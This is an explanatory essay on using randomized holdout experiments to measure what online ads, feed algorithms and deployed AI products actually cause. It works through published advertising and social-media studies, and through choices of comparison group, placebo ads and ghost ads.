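# Randomized holdouts and incrementality tests for deployed AI

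## Why usage figures do not show what an AI changed

In a holdout test, a company withholds a product from a randomly chosen group of people, called the holdout, and compares them with everyone else to find out what the product causes. Online advertisers use the method to learn whether their ads create sales or only reach people who would have bought anyway. It can also measure the benefits and harms of AI systems already in use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and the AI-written summaries above search results. The more familiar evidence about these systems, such as user counts, ratings, test scores and incident reports, includes no comparison with what would have happened without the system. Advertising is a good place to start because advertisers ran into this problem early and economists have studied their case in detail.

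### Sales that would have happened anyway

Suppose a shopper types "ebay shoes" into a search engine, clicks the eBay ad at the top of the page and buys a pair. A standard advertising report credits that sale to the ad. Crediting an outcome to whatever came just before it is called attribution. But the shopper had already named the shop, and an ordinary unpaid link to eBay would probably have worked just as well. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) gives this search as an extreme example, because such a person is very likely to buy shoes on eBay however much eBay advertises. The advertiser needs to know the ad's incrementality, meaning the sales that would not have happened without it.

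eBay put the question to a test. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report a series of large field experiments on the company's paid search ads, including one that randomized across 210 media markets (a geo experiment, which assigns whole regions and not individuals). Conventional estimates had looked at how sales moved with ad clicks. People who intend to buy are also the people who click, so those estimates came out far too high, and the true returns were a fraction of them. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. On other searches the ads did win over new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases the ads did not affect, and the average return was negative. The conventional figures made a loss look like a good investment.

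Attribution can also undercount effects. Lewis and colleagues point out that online ads cause some purchases in physical shops by people who never clicked, and a count of clicks misses all of these. An analyst therefore cannot correct the figures by subtracting a fixed percentage.

### What random assignment supplies

Usage figures do not show the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the product. Nobody can observe this directly, because a given person either had access to the product or did not. Random assignment provides a substitute. If chance decides who gets access, the people who get it (the treatment group) and those who do not (the control group) will be alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody recorded. The control group's behaviour can then be used to estimate what the treatment group would have done without the product.

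Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, describe a typical case. In 2015 a retailer ran a two-week campaign on Facebook aimed at 25.5 million users. Facebook assigned 70% of them at random to the treatment group and 30% to the control group, whose members saw whichever ad came next in line. Only 37% of the treatment group actually saw the campaign. The rest did not visit Facebook at the right moments, or other advertisers outbid the retailer. The table shows online purchases, scaled to 100,000 people in each group. (For confidentiality the researchers multiplied all purchase rates by an undisclosed constant, so only the proportions are real.)

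| Group | People | Buyers | Buyers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group, everyone | 100,000 | 45 | 45 |
| Treatment group, saw the ads | 37,000 | 29 | 79 |
| Treatment group, did not see them | 63,000 | 16 | 25 |
| Control group, everyone | 100,000 | 33 | 33 |

About 33 of the 45 purchases in the treatment group would have happened without the campaign, and the other 12 are incremental. Advertisers usually express this as lift, the extra purchases as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway, which is 38% here on the unrounded figures. An attribution report might credit the campaign with all 29 buyers who saw the ads, though about 17 of them would have bought anyway.

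Two random groups never match perfectly, so some of any difference between them is due to chance. A confidence interval accounts for this by giving a range of effects compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions. For this campaign the interval on the lift runs from 27% to 49%, which makes chance a poor explanation. Another campaign in the same collection had a lift of 1.0% with an interval from -3.5% to 5.7%, so those ads may have helped a little, done nothing or put people off. Six of the 14 campaigns that tracked purchases showed no statistically significant effect, though every campaign in the collection involved at least two million users. Even a very large test can have low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

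The 12 extra purchases per 100,000 are the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they used the product (here, saw the ads). The effect of use is the effect on the people whose use the assignment changed, here the 37% who saw the ads. Dividing the first effect by 0.37 gives the second, about 33 extra purchases per 100,000 viewers, a lift of 73% with an interval from 49% to 103%. The division is valid only if assignment had no effect on people who never saw the ads.

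These numbers also make it possible to see exactly what goes wrong when an analyst compares users with non-users. Write Y1 for a group's purchase rate with the ads and Y0 for its rate without them. Then:

Y1(viewers) − Y0(non-viewers) = [Y1(viewers) − Y0(viewers)] + [Y0(viewers) − Y0(non-viewers)]

79 − 25 = [79 − 46] + [46 − 25] = 33 + 21

The first bracket is the effect of the ads. The second is selection bias, a gap between the two kinds of people that would have existed with no campaign at all. The figure of 46 comes from the experiment, and no record of what viewers did contains it. Someone who took the whole gap for the effect would report a lift of 216% in place of 73%. (The paper prints 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates and not the increase.)

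Ad viewers differ from non-viewers partly because people who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online. Facebook's delivery system adds to this difference by learning during a campaign which users are likely to buy and favouring them. Competing advertisers' bids then determine which of those users each advertiser reaches.

### How far statistical adjustment gets

An analyst with no control group can try to remove selection bias by comparing the ad's viewers only with similar non-viewers. This works if the records include everything that affects both who sees the ad and who buys, but nobody can check that without an experiment.

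Gordon and colleagues checked this using experiments from 15 Facebook campaigns, covering 500 million user records. For each campaign, they ignored the control group, estimated the lift from the treatment group alone, and compared that estimate with the experimental result. Their simplest method matched people on age and gender. The more elaborate methods compared people with similar propensity scores (the probability of seeing the ad, estimated from a long list of characteristics), modelled purchases by regression, or did both.

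For the retailer in the table, the best of these methods gave an estimate of 74%, close to the true 73%. For another campaign, the experiment measured a lift of 2.4%, but the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. For a third, also with a true lift of 2.4%, nearly all the methods produced negative estimates, which would mean the ads had reduced sales. In half of the 14 campaigns that tracked purchases, the estimates were off by more than a factor of three with every method. No method was consistently the best, so an analyst could not have known in advance which estimate to trust.

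Part of the reason is that the effects are so small compared with the ordinary variation between people. Lewis and colleagues work through a retailer whose customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. A campaign that raises sales by 5%, or $0.35 a person, is a success. With two groups of equal size, the share of the variation in spending that the ads explain is

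R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² = 0.0000054

An unrecorded trait that explains 0.01% of the variation (an R² of 0.0001) would therefore account for more than ten times as much of it as the ads do, and no analyst can rule out an influence that small.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether richer data and newer methods would close the gap. It repeated the exercise on 663 Facebook experiments from 2019 and 2020, using deep learning models and more than 5,000 recorded features per user. One method grouped people by propensity score. The other, double machine learning, predicted both exposure and purchase from the recorded features and corrected for errors that such predictions introduce. The table gives the median lift from each approach.

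| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The typical error in a single campaign was larger than these medians suggest. For double machine learning, the better method overall, it was 115, 103 and 57 percentage points for the three kinds of outcome. Adjustment improved on the raw comparison of viewers with non-viewers in roughly four cases out of five, but the results were seldom accurate enough to be useful. Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure more to the data than to the models. Who sees an ad depends on the details of each split-second auction, and platforms do not normally keep those details.

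Facebook employees co-wrote both comparisons, and Facebook offers advertisers these experiments for free. But the results imply that the usual methods overstate the effect of Facebook's ads, and a company that sells ads would have little reason to invent that finding.

Statistical adjustment can work. In a well-known job training dataset, early methods failed to reproduce the experimental result, but improved methods later succeeded. Ad delivery is an unusually hard case because software picks out likely buyers. The errors in the Facebook studies also tended to be smaller when the outcome was rare in the control group, since there is little selection to correct when almost nobody reaches the outcome without the ad. Errors may be larger for AI, because people wrote emails, fixed code, passed exams and looked up their symptoms long before chatbots existed.

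### The same gap in evidence about AI

Counting usage is a form of attribution, because it credits the AI with every task it handled, regardless of what would have happened without it. Suppose a company reports that its AI assistant handled 10,000 customer questions last month. Without the assistant, some of those customers would have found the answer on a help page, some would have telephoned, and some would have given up. The assistant made a different difference to each group, but every question adds the same amount to the count. Comparing users with non-users brings back selection bias. Programmers who take up a coding assistant may finish more work than colleagues who do not, but they may already have been faster or had work better suited to the tool. The bias could equally run the other way, if people who are struggling are more likely to use the assistant.

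Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. Users can say whether an answer seemed good, but they can only guess what would have happened without it. Surveys also often miss people who gave up on the product.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score an AI system, usually with no user involved. It measures what the system can do. The system's effect on people also depends on whether they use it for those tasks, whether they notice its mistakes, and how well they were managing before. A model that answers 90% of medical questions correctly adds little for a doctor who already gets 95% of them right, and could do damage if the doctor starts deferring to it.

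Incident reports are the equivalent of usage figures for harm, and like clicks, they can overstate or understate an AI system's effect. A fraudster who wrote a message with a chatbot might have sent much the same message from a template, so a report of the fraud can overstate what the chatbot added. A slow loss of skill, or a worse decision that nobody connects with an AI system, produces no report. Unlike an average, one well-documented case can establish that a kind of harm is possible, which may be the best evidence anyone has for a very rare harm, but it cannot establish how much more of that harm occurs because the system exists.

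When AI companies run randomized experiments, they usually run A/B tests, which give one random group version A of a product and another group version B. An A/B test measures the difference between the versions, so it cannot detect an effect they share. Suppose students using a tutoring chatbot average 70 on an exam with version A and 72 with version B. The company would release B and record an improvement. If the same students would have averaged 74 with no chatbot, both versions lower scores, and no number of further A/B tests between versions would reveal it. A holdout test would, because one of its groups does not get the chatbot.

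A company can combine the two designs. Gordon and colleagues drew their 663 comparisons from 563 advertising tests, 75 of which had more than one treatment group, each with its own control group. Such a test lets an advertiser learn which of two ads works better and whether either was worth running.

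## Choosing the comparison: never had it, lost it, or had another version

An experiment measures a product's effect relative to an alternative, which the experiment's designers choose. Suppose a law firm gave its staff an AI assistant two years ago and now wants to measure its effect. If the firm kept a random group without it from the start, it can compare the two groups today. If not, it can take the assistant away from some of the people who use it, or give some of them a different model. All three tests could be randomized and still give different results, because each compares the assistant with a different alternative.

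### Three comparisons

Comparing users with people who never had the product shows what the product has changed since it arrived. Taking it away from a random group of current users shows what would happen if the company withdrew it now. If users stop only for a limited time, this is called a deactivation experiment, and researchers have run one with ChatGPT. An A/B test gives a random group another version, and shows only whether that version does better or worse.

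Some notation makes the relation between the first two exact. Let N be the average outcome among people who never had the product, H the average among people who have it, and R the average among people who had it and lost it. Then:

H − N = (H − R) + (R − N)

The left side is the effect of having the product compared with never having had it. A removal study measures only H − R. The remainder, R − N, is the effect that persists in people after the product is removed, such as a habit or a skill they gained or lost by using it.

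Suppose lawyers who never had the assistant write 10 memos a week and lawyers who have it write 12, a gain of 2. If lawyers who lose the assistant drop to 9 because they are out of practice, a removal study would measure a gain of 3. The lost skill is a harm caused by the assistant, but it raises the measured gain. If the lawyers instead picked up good templates from the assistant and drop only to 11.5, the measured gain is 0.5. Both figures correctly forecast what the firm would lose by cancelling its subscription today, but the gain from having had the assistant is 2.

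### No AI, or no access to one company's AI

People without the product will use something else, and the designers have to decide what to allow. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, trials that measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Some limited the control group to internet search or other non-AI tools, while others let it consult human experts or use alternative software. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to the older tool.

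Now that several companies sell similar systems, the biggest choice is between a control group with no AI and one that lacks only the tested company's AI. If customer service agents resolved 50 cases a day with no AI, 60 with a rival's assistant and 62 with the tested one, the tested assistant would add 12 cases a day compared with no AI and 2 compared with the rival's. An employer choosing a supplier needs the 2-case figure, while a government studying what AI has done to the job needs the 12-case figure.

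The choice of comparison matters even more when measuring harm. Suppose five chatbots are equally willing to write fraudulent messages. If one disappeared, fraudsters would move to the other four, so a test of each company's product would show that it adds almost no fraud. If all five disappeared, fraud might fall a great deal. A company deciding about its own product can reasonably ask what it adds to a world that contains its rivals, but adding up the companies' results would not give the effect of AI as a whole.

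### Twitter's timeline holdout

Once everyone has a product, a company can no longer pick a random group of people who never had it, so it has to choose that group at launch. Twitter did this in 2016, when it introduced machine-learning models that selected and ordered the posts in each user's home timeline. It kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout with a random 4% of accounts that had the personalized timeline.

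New accounts entered the experiment at random when people created them, so the holdout kept gaining new users, and each account stayed in its group permanently. By 2020 the holdout included nearly two million daily active accounts. People in the treatment group could temporarily switch back to seeing the newest posts first on some devices, but the researchers still counted them as treated, which makes this an intention-to-treat comparison. Holdout users continued to get personalized search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. The experiment therefore measures the effect of personalizing the home timeline when other parts of the platform are already personalized.

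To find out whether the new timeline favoured some politicians, the researchers counted how many people in each group encountered at least one post from a given set. An encounter meant that at least half of the post stayed on the screen for half a second. They then calculated an amplification ratio:

amplification = (share of treatment group reached ÷ share of control group reached) − 1

If a party's posts reach 3% of the treatment group and 2% of the control group, their amplification is 50%. Amplification of 0% means personalization made no difference to their reach.

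The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, covering April to August 2020. Personalization increased the reach of all the major parties, in some cases by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it helped the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada it increased reach by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about such algorithms.

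When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, the link with party disappeared. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two legislators from one party each reach 10% of the control group and 20% of the treatment group, so each has an amplification of 100%. If the same people see both legislators in each group, the party's reach also rises from 10% to 20%, and its amplification is 100%. But if their audiences overlap completely in the control group and not at all in the treatment group, the party's reach rises from 10% to 40%, and its amplification is 300%. Random assignment ensures that the personalized timeline caused these differences in reach. It takes a separate judgement to decide whether a party's combined reach or a typical politician's reach is the better measure of favouritism.

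The holdout users also saw posts that other people had shared because of the personalized timeline. The researchers expect that this interference made the measured differences smaller than the true ones.

### Facebook's no-ads holdout

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. Platforms keep such groups to measure the cumulative effect of many A/B tests, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The researchers say they "stumbled upon" this group, and they used it to study whether ads make Facebook worse for its users.

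Facebook uses a calculation on each new user's ID to assign them at random to one of two groups, and they stay in that group for as long as they use Facebook. In March and April 2022, the researchers surveyed users from both groups in 13 countries. The published version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), covers 53,083 people.

The survey offered each person a sum of money to stop using Facebook for a month. Chance set the sum at one of nine values from $5 to $100, and the person could only accept or refuse. Respondents knew that some of those who accepted would later get the offer for real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then modelled the probability of refusing an offer of p dollars:

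Pr(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × ln p)))

The data determine a and b separately for each group. Half the people refuse when a + b × ln p = 0, so the median valuation of a month of Facebook is p = exp(−a/b).

This came to $31.04 for people who saw ads and $31.95 for people who did not. The difference is about 90 cents, with a 95% interval from a $3.06 decrease with ads to a $1.25 increase. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference was $3.18 a month, about 10% of the valuation. The null result therefore makes a large effect on the typical user's valuation unlikely, though a loss of a dollar or two remains possible.

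Showing people ads reduced their time on Facebook by 9.4%. An analyst who measured only time would have concluded that ads made the product worse, even though they had no clear effect on valuations. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, which owns Facebook and earns its money from ads, but they published both results.

Some users could also have left Facebook during those nine years. If ads drove away the users who disliked them most, the survey would have missed those users and made the ads look less harmful than they were. The researchers found little sign of this. The median respondent in each group had used Facebook for more than 11 years, and the two medians differed by only 11 days. But this means most respondents had joined before the holdout began in 2013, so some members of the no-ads group may have seen feed ads before then, although the paper describes them as never having seen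 any.

Finally, the no-ads group used a Facebook funded by ads shown to the other 99.5%. The study estimates what changes when one person stops seeing ads. If nobody saw ads, Facebook would have different content and perhaps a subscription fee. The same limit applies to a small holdout from an AI product, because its members live among people who have the product.

### What a long holdout costs

A company has to set up a holdout before it makes the changes it wants to measure. Datadog, which sells software for running experiments, warns its customers that a holdout usually cannot measure the effects of earlier changes. Companies also tend to end the comparison as soon as a trial finishes. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in early 2024 in which Alibaba tested an AI assistant on 5,940 new customer service agents. The control group worked without the assistant for four weeks,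 and Alibaba gave it to every agent the next day. The trial can show the assistant's effects over four weeks but not over a year, because no control group remains.

Looking for non-users afterwards does not solve the problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared software developers who used AI with those who did not after each release of a new AI model. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, only 36 developers still had any month without recorded AI use, and the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. The few people who still avoid a tool that almost everyone uses are also unlikely to resemble the rest, so comparing them with users reintroduces selection bias.

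Keeping the old product running also takes work. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* points out that engineers must maintain two code paths, and that the results become untrustworthy if the old path breaks and nobody fixes it. If a search company withheld AI summaries from 1% of users but let its ordinary results deteriorate, the summaries would look better than they are. People in the holdout also miss out if the product is good, and those in Facebook's do not know they are in one, which raises a question of consent.

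In *SQR* (2018), researchers at LinkedIn report that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything. They recommend a holdout only when a team has a clear question, such as whether people will use a feature differently as they get used to it. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered experts from 15 online platforms, where experiments typically last between three days and three months. The experts agreed that short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

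That is a good argument against a long holdout for every small change, but a weaker one against a long holdout for a new AI product. Two months is still a short time for someone to lose a skill or come to depend on a chatbot, and the platforms' usual metrics, such as visits and clicks, would not detect either. The same experts also listed new products among the cases where early results can be a poor guide to later ones. A holdout of 0.5% or 1% leaves nearly everyone with the product, so a company with millions of users and a definite question about slow effects doesn't give up much by running one.

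### Switching on and switching off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a feed that its algorithm selected and ordered and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to test whether adding an algorithm and removing it have opposite effects. They recruited active US users, asked which feed each one already used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. The main sample has 4,965 people.

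At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly switched about half of each group to the other feed. This gave them two experiments, one turning the algorithm on for people who had been without it and the other turning it off for people who had been using it. The table compares those who switched with those who stayed, showing effects in percentage points with 95% intervals in brackets.

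| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

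None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21), and switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

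The last row of the table suggests an explanation. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative political activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these people would still see the activists' posts after switching the algorithm off. The researchers checked what chronological feeds would have contained for people in the switching-on experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm than for those who had not.

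In the notation above, H − N is 0.124 and H − R is −0.017, so R − N is 0.141. On these figures, all of the algorithm's effect on opinion persisted after it was removed. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.05 for R − N, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But the calculation treats the two starting groups as alike, even though people had chosen their own feeds. Those on the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it. The algorithmic feed was also the default, so many of the chronological users had probably seen it before, which makes the group only an approximation of people who never had it.

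The experiment changes how to interpret an earlier removal study. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The algorithm may have had no influence on attitudes, or it may have already influenced them in ways that three months without it did not undo. The X results make the second explanation plausible but don't establish it, because X in 2023 was a different platform with different content.

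A removal study that finds no effect therefore shows only that taking the product away, for that long, from people who already had it, did not change the outcome. If a study removed a chatbot for a month and found no change in users' writing ability, the chatbot might never have affected their writing, or it might have affected it in a way that a month without it could not reverse. A positive result may overstate the product's benefit, because people who have just lost a tool may do worse than people who never learned to rely on it. Longer removals help separate a brief disruption from a lasting loss, but even a long one cannot supply N.

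A company that kept no holdout at launch can partly make up for it by withholding the product from a random share of new customers, much as Twitter and Facebook assigned new accounts. The customers in this group will never have had the product, though many will already have used a rival's AI. The test also doesn't directly measure the product's effect on people who joined earlier.

### Comparing one version with another

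The results of successive A/B tests are hard to add up. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft teams, describes replacing three models that suggest edits to programmers with a single model, in two steps. The first step cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) by 59% compared with the original system. The second step increased it by 21% compared with the system from the first step.

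The Microsoft teams warn against multiplying the two results, because the tests had different control groups and do not establish the cumulative effect. The product, 0.41 × 1.21 = 0.50, would mean that the final system produces half as much text as the original. That figure is correct only if the second change would have had the same proportional effect under the conditions of the first test. A small holdout left on the original system throughout would have measured the cumulative effect directly.

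A company deciding on a safeguard needs to compare two versions of its product, since it will keep the product either way. Facebook ran such a test by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality safeguards, including those against clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active than others by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A one-month test would have suggested that the safeguards reduced engagement, when in the long run they increased it. The experts in that workshop considered such reversals rare, but named changes to content quality as one area where they occur. A company testing a safeguard on a chatbot therefore has reason to run the test for longer than usual.

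### When the model changes during the trial

AI companies often update their models, sometimes without telling users. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing many more requests after the researcher's team had designed its study, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. A trial that lasts months is likely to encounter such changes.

If everyone in the treatment group gets the update at the same time, the comparison remains valid. Chance still determined who had access, and both groups lived through the same months. But the trial now measures the effect of access to a changing service. Consider a 12-week trial in which the old model saves people 2 hours a week for the first nine weeks and a new model saves them 6 hours a week for the last three. The average effect is

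(9 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 12 = 3 hours a week

which describes neither model. An employer deciding whether to subscribe to the service might find the average useful, because the company will go on updating it. A regulator asking about the new model would not.

If the update reaches some people in the treatment group before others, the trial measures the effect of a mixture of versions. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a threat to validity, because the treatment is no longer a single version. The difference between everyone with access and everyone without it is still the average effect of that mixture. But researchers cannot compare early recipients with late ones to measure the update's effect unless the order was randomized. Paying customers, for instance, may get new models early and may also be heavier users.

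Researchers can prevent updates during the trial by arranging with the developer to keep one version fixed throughout, though they may end up with a precise result about a model that nobody uses any more. Or they can record the date of each update and compare the treatment and control groups separately before and after it. Both comparisons are valid, but a larger effect after the update could come from the better model or from users who had become more skilled. To isolate the update's effect, researchers need a third randomly assigned group that stays on the old model.

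The alternative can change too. In the 2020 Facebook study, the control group had the usual algorithmic feed, and the treatment group had a chronological one. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. But Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, some to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% while those changes were in effect.

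In a rough calculation, if the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set to 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59.1, or 41% lower. Without a 24% reduction, it would have been about 78 (59.1 / 0.76), so the ordinary algorithm's share would have been only 22% lower. The true correction could be quite different, because the period that Bagchi and colleagues identified covers only a little over half of the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The random assignment was sound throughout, but a result about an emergency version of Facebook's algorithm should not be taken as a result about the everyday one. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, raises the same objection to a more recent Meta-backed study.

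### Matching the comparison to the decision

The right comparison puts each option that the decision-maker is considering into one of the groups.

| Decision | Groups to compare | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a product | People who get it and people who never had it, with the holdout continuing after launch | Whether the holdout should go without all AI or only this product |
| Withdraw a product | Current users who lose it and current users who keep it | Effects that remain after removal, and future customers who will never have had it |
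| Add a safeguard | People who have the product with the safeguard and people who have it without | Effects that reverse over time, and other updates that reach only one group |

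## Withholding from individuals: placebo ads, whole-group comparisons and ghost ads

When a company withholds a product from individual users, many of the users who still have access never encounter it. In the Facebook campaign described earlier, only 37% of the treatment group saw the ads. Facebook could identify those people, but it is harder to identify the control group members who would have seen the ads, because they saw something else. To work around this, advertisers have tried showing the control group a placebo ad, comparing everyone in the treatment group with everyone in the control group, and having the ad platform record each time it would have shown the ad.

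### Placebo ads

In a placebo test, the advertiser splits its audience at random and runs two campaigns with the same settings. One campaign shows the treatment group the real ad, and the other shows the control group an unrelated placebo ad, often a charity's public service announcement. The analyst then compares purchases by people who saw the real ad with purchases by people who saw the placebo, leaving out everyone who saw neither. If the platform delivers both ads in the same way, the people who saw the placebo are the ones who would have seen the real ad.

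Someone has to pay for the charity ads that the control group sees as placebos. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) calculate in *Ghost Ads* that placebo ads for a 30% control group would raise the cost of a test by 43% (30/70). They also note that only 8 of 25 display-ad experiments at Yahoo used placebo ads.

A placebo also replaces the ads that people would otherwise see. If a shoe company stops advertising, its rivals' ads may fill some of the space and win some of its customers. A control group shown charity ads in that space doesn't see the rivals' ads, so the test doesn't measure what the company gains by displacing them.

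The more serious problem is that modern platforms may show two different ads to different kinds of people. Johnson and colleagues imagine a campaign for Christian Louboutin, a maker of expensive women's shoes, with an ad for a sea turtle rescue charity as the placebo. An older ad system, which delivers an agreed number of ads to an agreed audience, would deliver both ads the same way. A newer system, like Facebook's, learns during the campaign who responds to each ad. Random assignment makes the two groups alike overall, but the system soon shows the shoe ad mostly to women who visit fashion sites in one group and the turtle ad mostly to men who visit nature sites in the other. The people shown the shoe ad would buy more Louboutin shoes even without it, so a useless shoe ad would appear to work.

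The bias can also hide a real effect, as Think with Google's *A Revolution in Measuring Ad Effectiveness* points out. By 2014, about two thirds of spending on online display ads went through such systems.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, saw this happen in a recruitment campaign they ran on Facebook with the City of Detroit in 2018. They requested the same audience for two placebo ads, but women made up 57.0% of the people who saw the ad for an anti-truancy programme and 50.8% of those who saw the ad for a youth sports charity. If two placebos reach different groups of people, at least one of those groups must differ from the people who would see the real ad.

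Google's partial remedy was to make the delivery system treat the real ad and the placebo as one ad. Both groups then contain the same mix of people. But the system selects people who might like either shoes or turtles, so the test measures the shoe ad's effect on a different audience from the one the real campaign would have reached.

### Comparing everyone assigned

The advertiser can instead target its ads at one random group, withhold them from another, and compare all purchases in the two groups, regardless of who saw an ad. Nobody pays for placebos, and the delivery software cannot bias the result by choosing who sees the ads, because the comparison still includes the people it skips. The only condition is that the ads must not influence who is included in the comparison. *Online Advertising Incrementality Testing* (Barajas, Bhamidipati and Shanahan, 2022) suggests including everyone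 who visits the websites where the ads might appear.

This comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect, and its weakness is dilution. Let π be the share of people who would see the ad, and let τ be the ad's average effect on them. The ad has no effect on the rest. As Gordon and colleagues show, the effect on the whole group is a weighted average:

whole-group effect = π × τ + (1 − π) × 0 = πτ

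Averaging over everyone therefore shrinks the effect, but it doesn't shrink the chance variation in each person's purchases to match. Analysts compare the two with a t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance produces. A t-statistic above about 2 counts as statistically significant by the usual standard. With n people in each group, and purchases that vary from person to person with variance σ², the two possible comparisons give:

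t (everyone) = πτ / √(2σ² / n)

t (only those who would see the ad) = τ / √(2σ² / πn)

The second is larger by a factor of 1/√π, so the whole-group comparison needs an n that is 1/π times as large to match it.

Suppose each group has one million people, 10% of whom would see the ad. The ad raises the purchase rate among those people from 1.0% to 1.1%, and the rate for everyone else is 1.0%.

| | Everyone assigned | Only those who would see the ad |
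|---|---|---|
| People per group | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Buyers, control group | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Buyers, treatment group | 10,100 | 1,100 |
| Extra buyers | 100 | 100 |
| Standard error of the difference | 141 | 44.5 |
| t-statistic | 0.71 | 2.25 |

(The standard errors use the control group's variance, 0.01 × 0.99, for both groups. Using each group's own variance lowers the second t-statistic to 2.19.)

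Both columns contain the same 100 extra buyers, but the first also contains 900,000 people per group whom the ad never reached. The number of them who buy varies by more than 100 from one random group to the next. An analyst using the first column would see no clear effect, and would need ten million people per group to match the second column's t-statistic. Johnson and colleagues report that where a platform has no advance list of eligible people, the share who see an ad can be 3% or less, and the whole-group test then needs at least 33 times as many people.

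The 1/π rule assumes that purchases vary equally among people who would and would not see the ad. When the people who would see it buy more often, as they usually do, the penalty is somewhat smaller. An advertiser can also reduce the penalty by reaching more people. Barajas and colleagues consider a pool of 100 million users with a 10% control group. To detect a 15% lift, an advertiser would have to show ads to 8 million people with a whole-group comparison, but only 1.28 million if it could identify the control users who would have seen the ad. For a 5% lift, the figures are 27 million and 11.4 million. The ratio is much smaller because reaching 27% of the pool dilutes the effect less than reaching 8%.

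### Ghost ads

A ghost ad is a record that someone in the control group would have seen the tested ad. It lets the analyst identify these people without showing them a placebo. When someone opens a page with space for an ad, the platform runs an auction among advertisers. If the tested ad wins, the platform shows it to people in the treatment group. For people in the control group, it shows another advertiser's ad and records a ghost ad. The analyst then compares people in the treatment group who saw the tested ad at least once with people in the control group who have at least one ghost ad.

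The delivery software handles only one tested ad, so it targets the same kind of person in both groups. The control group sees whatever would fill the space if the advertiser stopped advertising, including rivals' ads, and the advertiser doesn't have to buy placebo ads.

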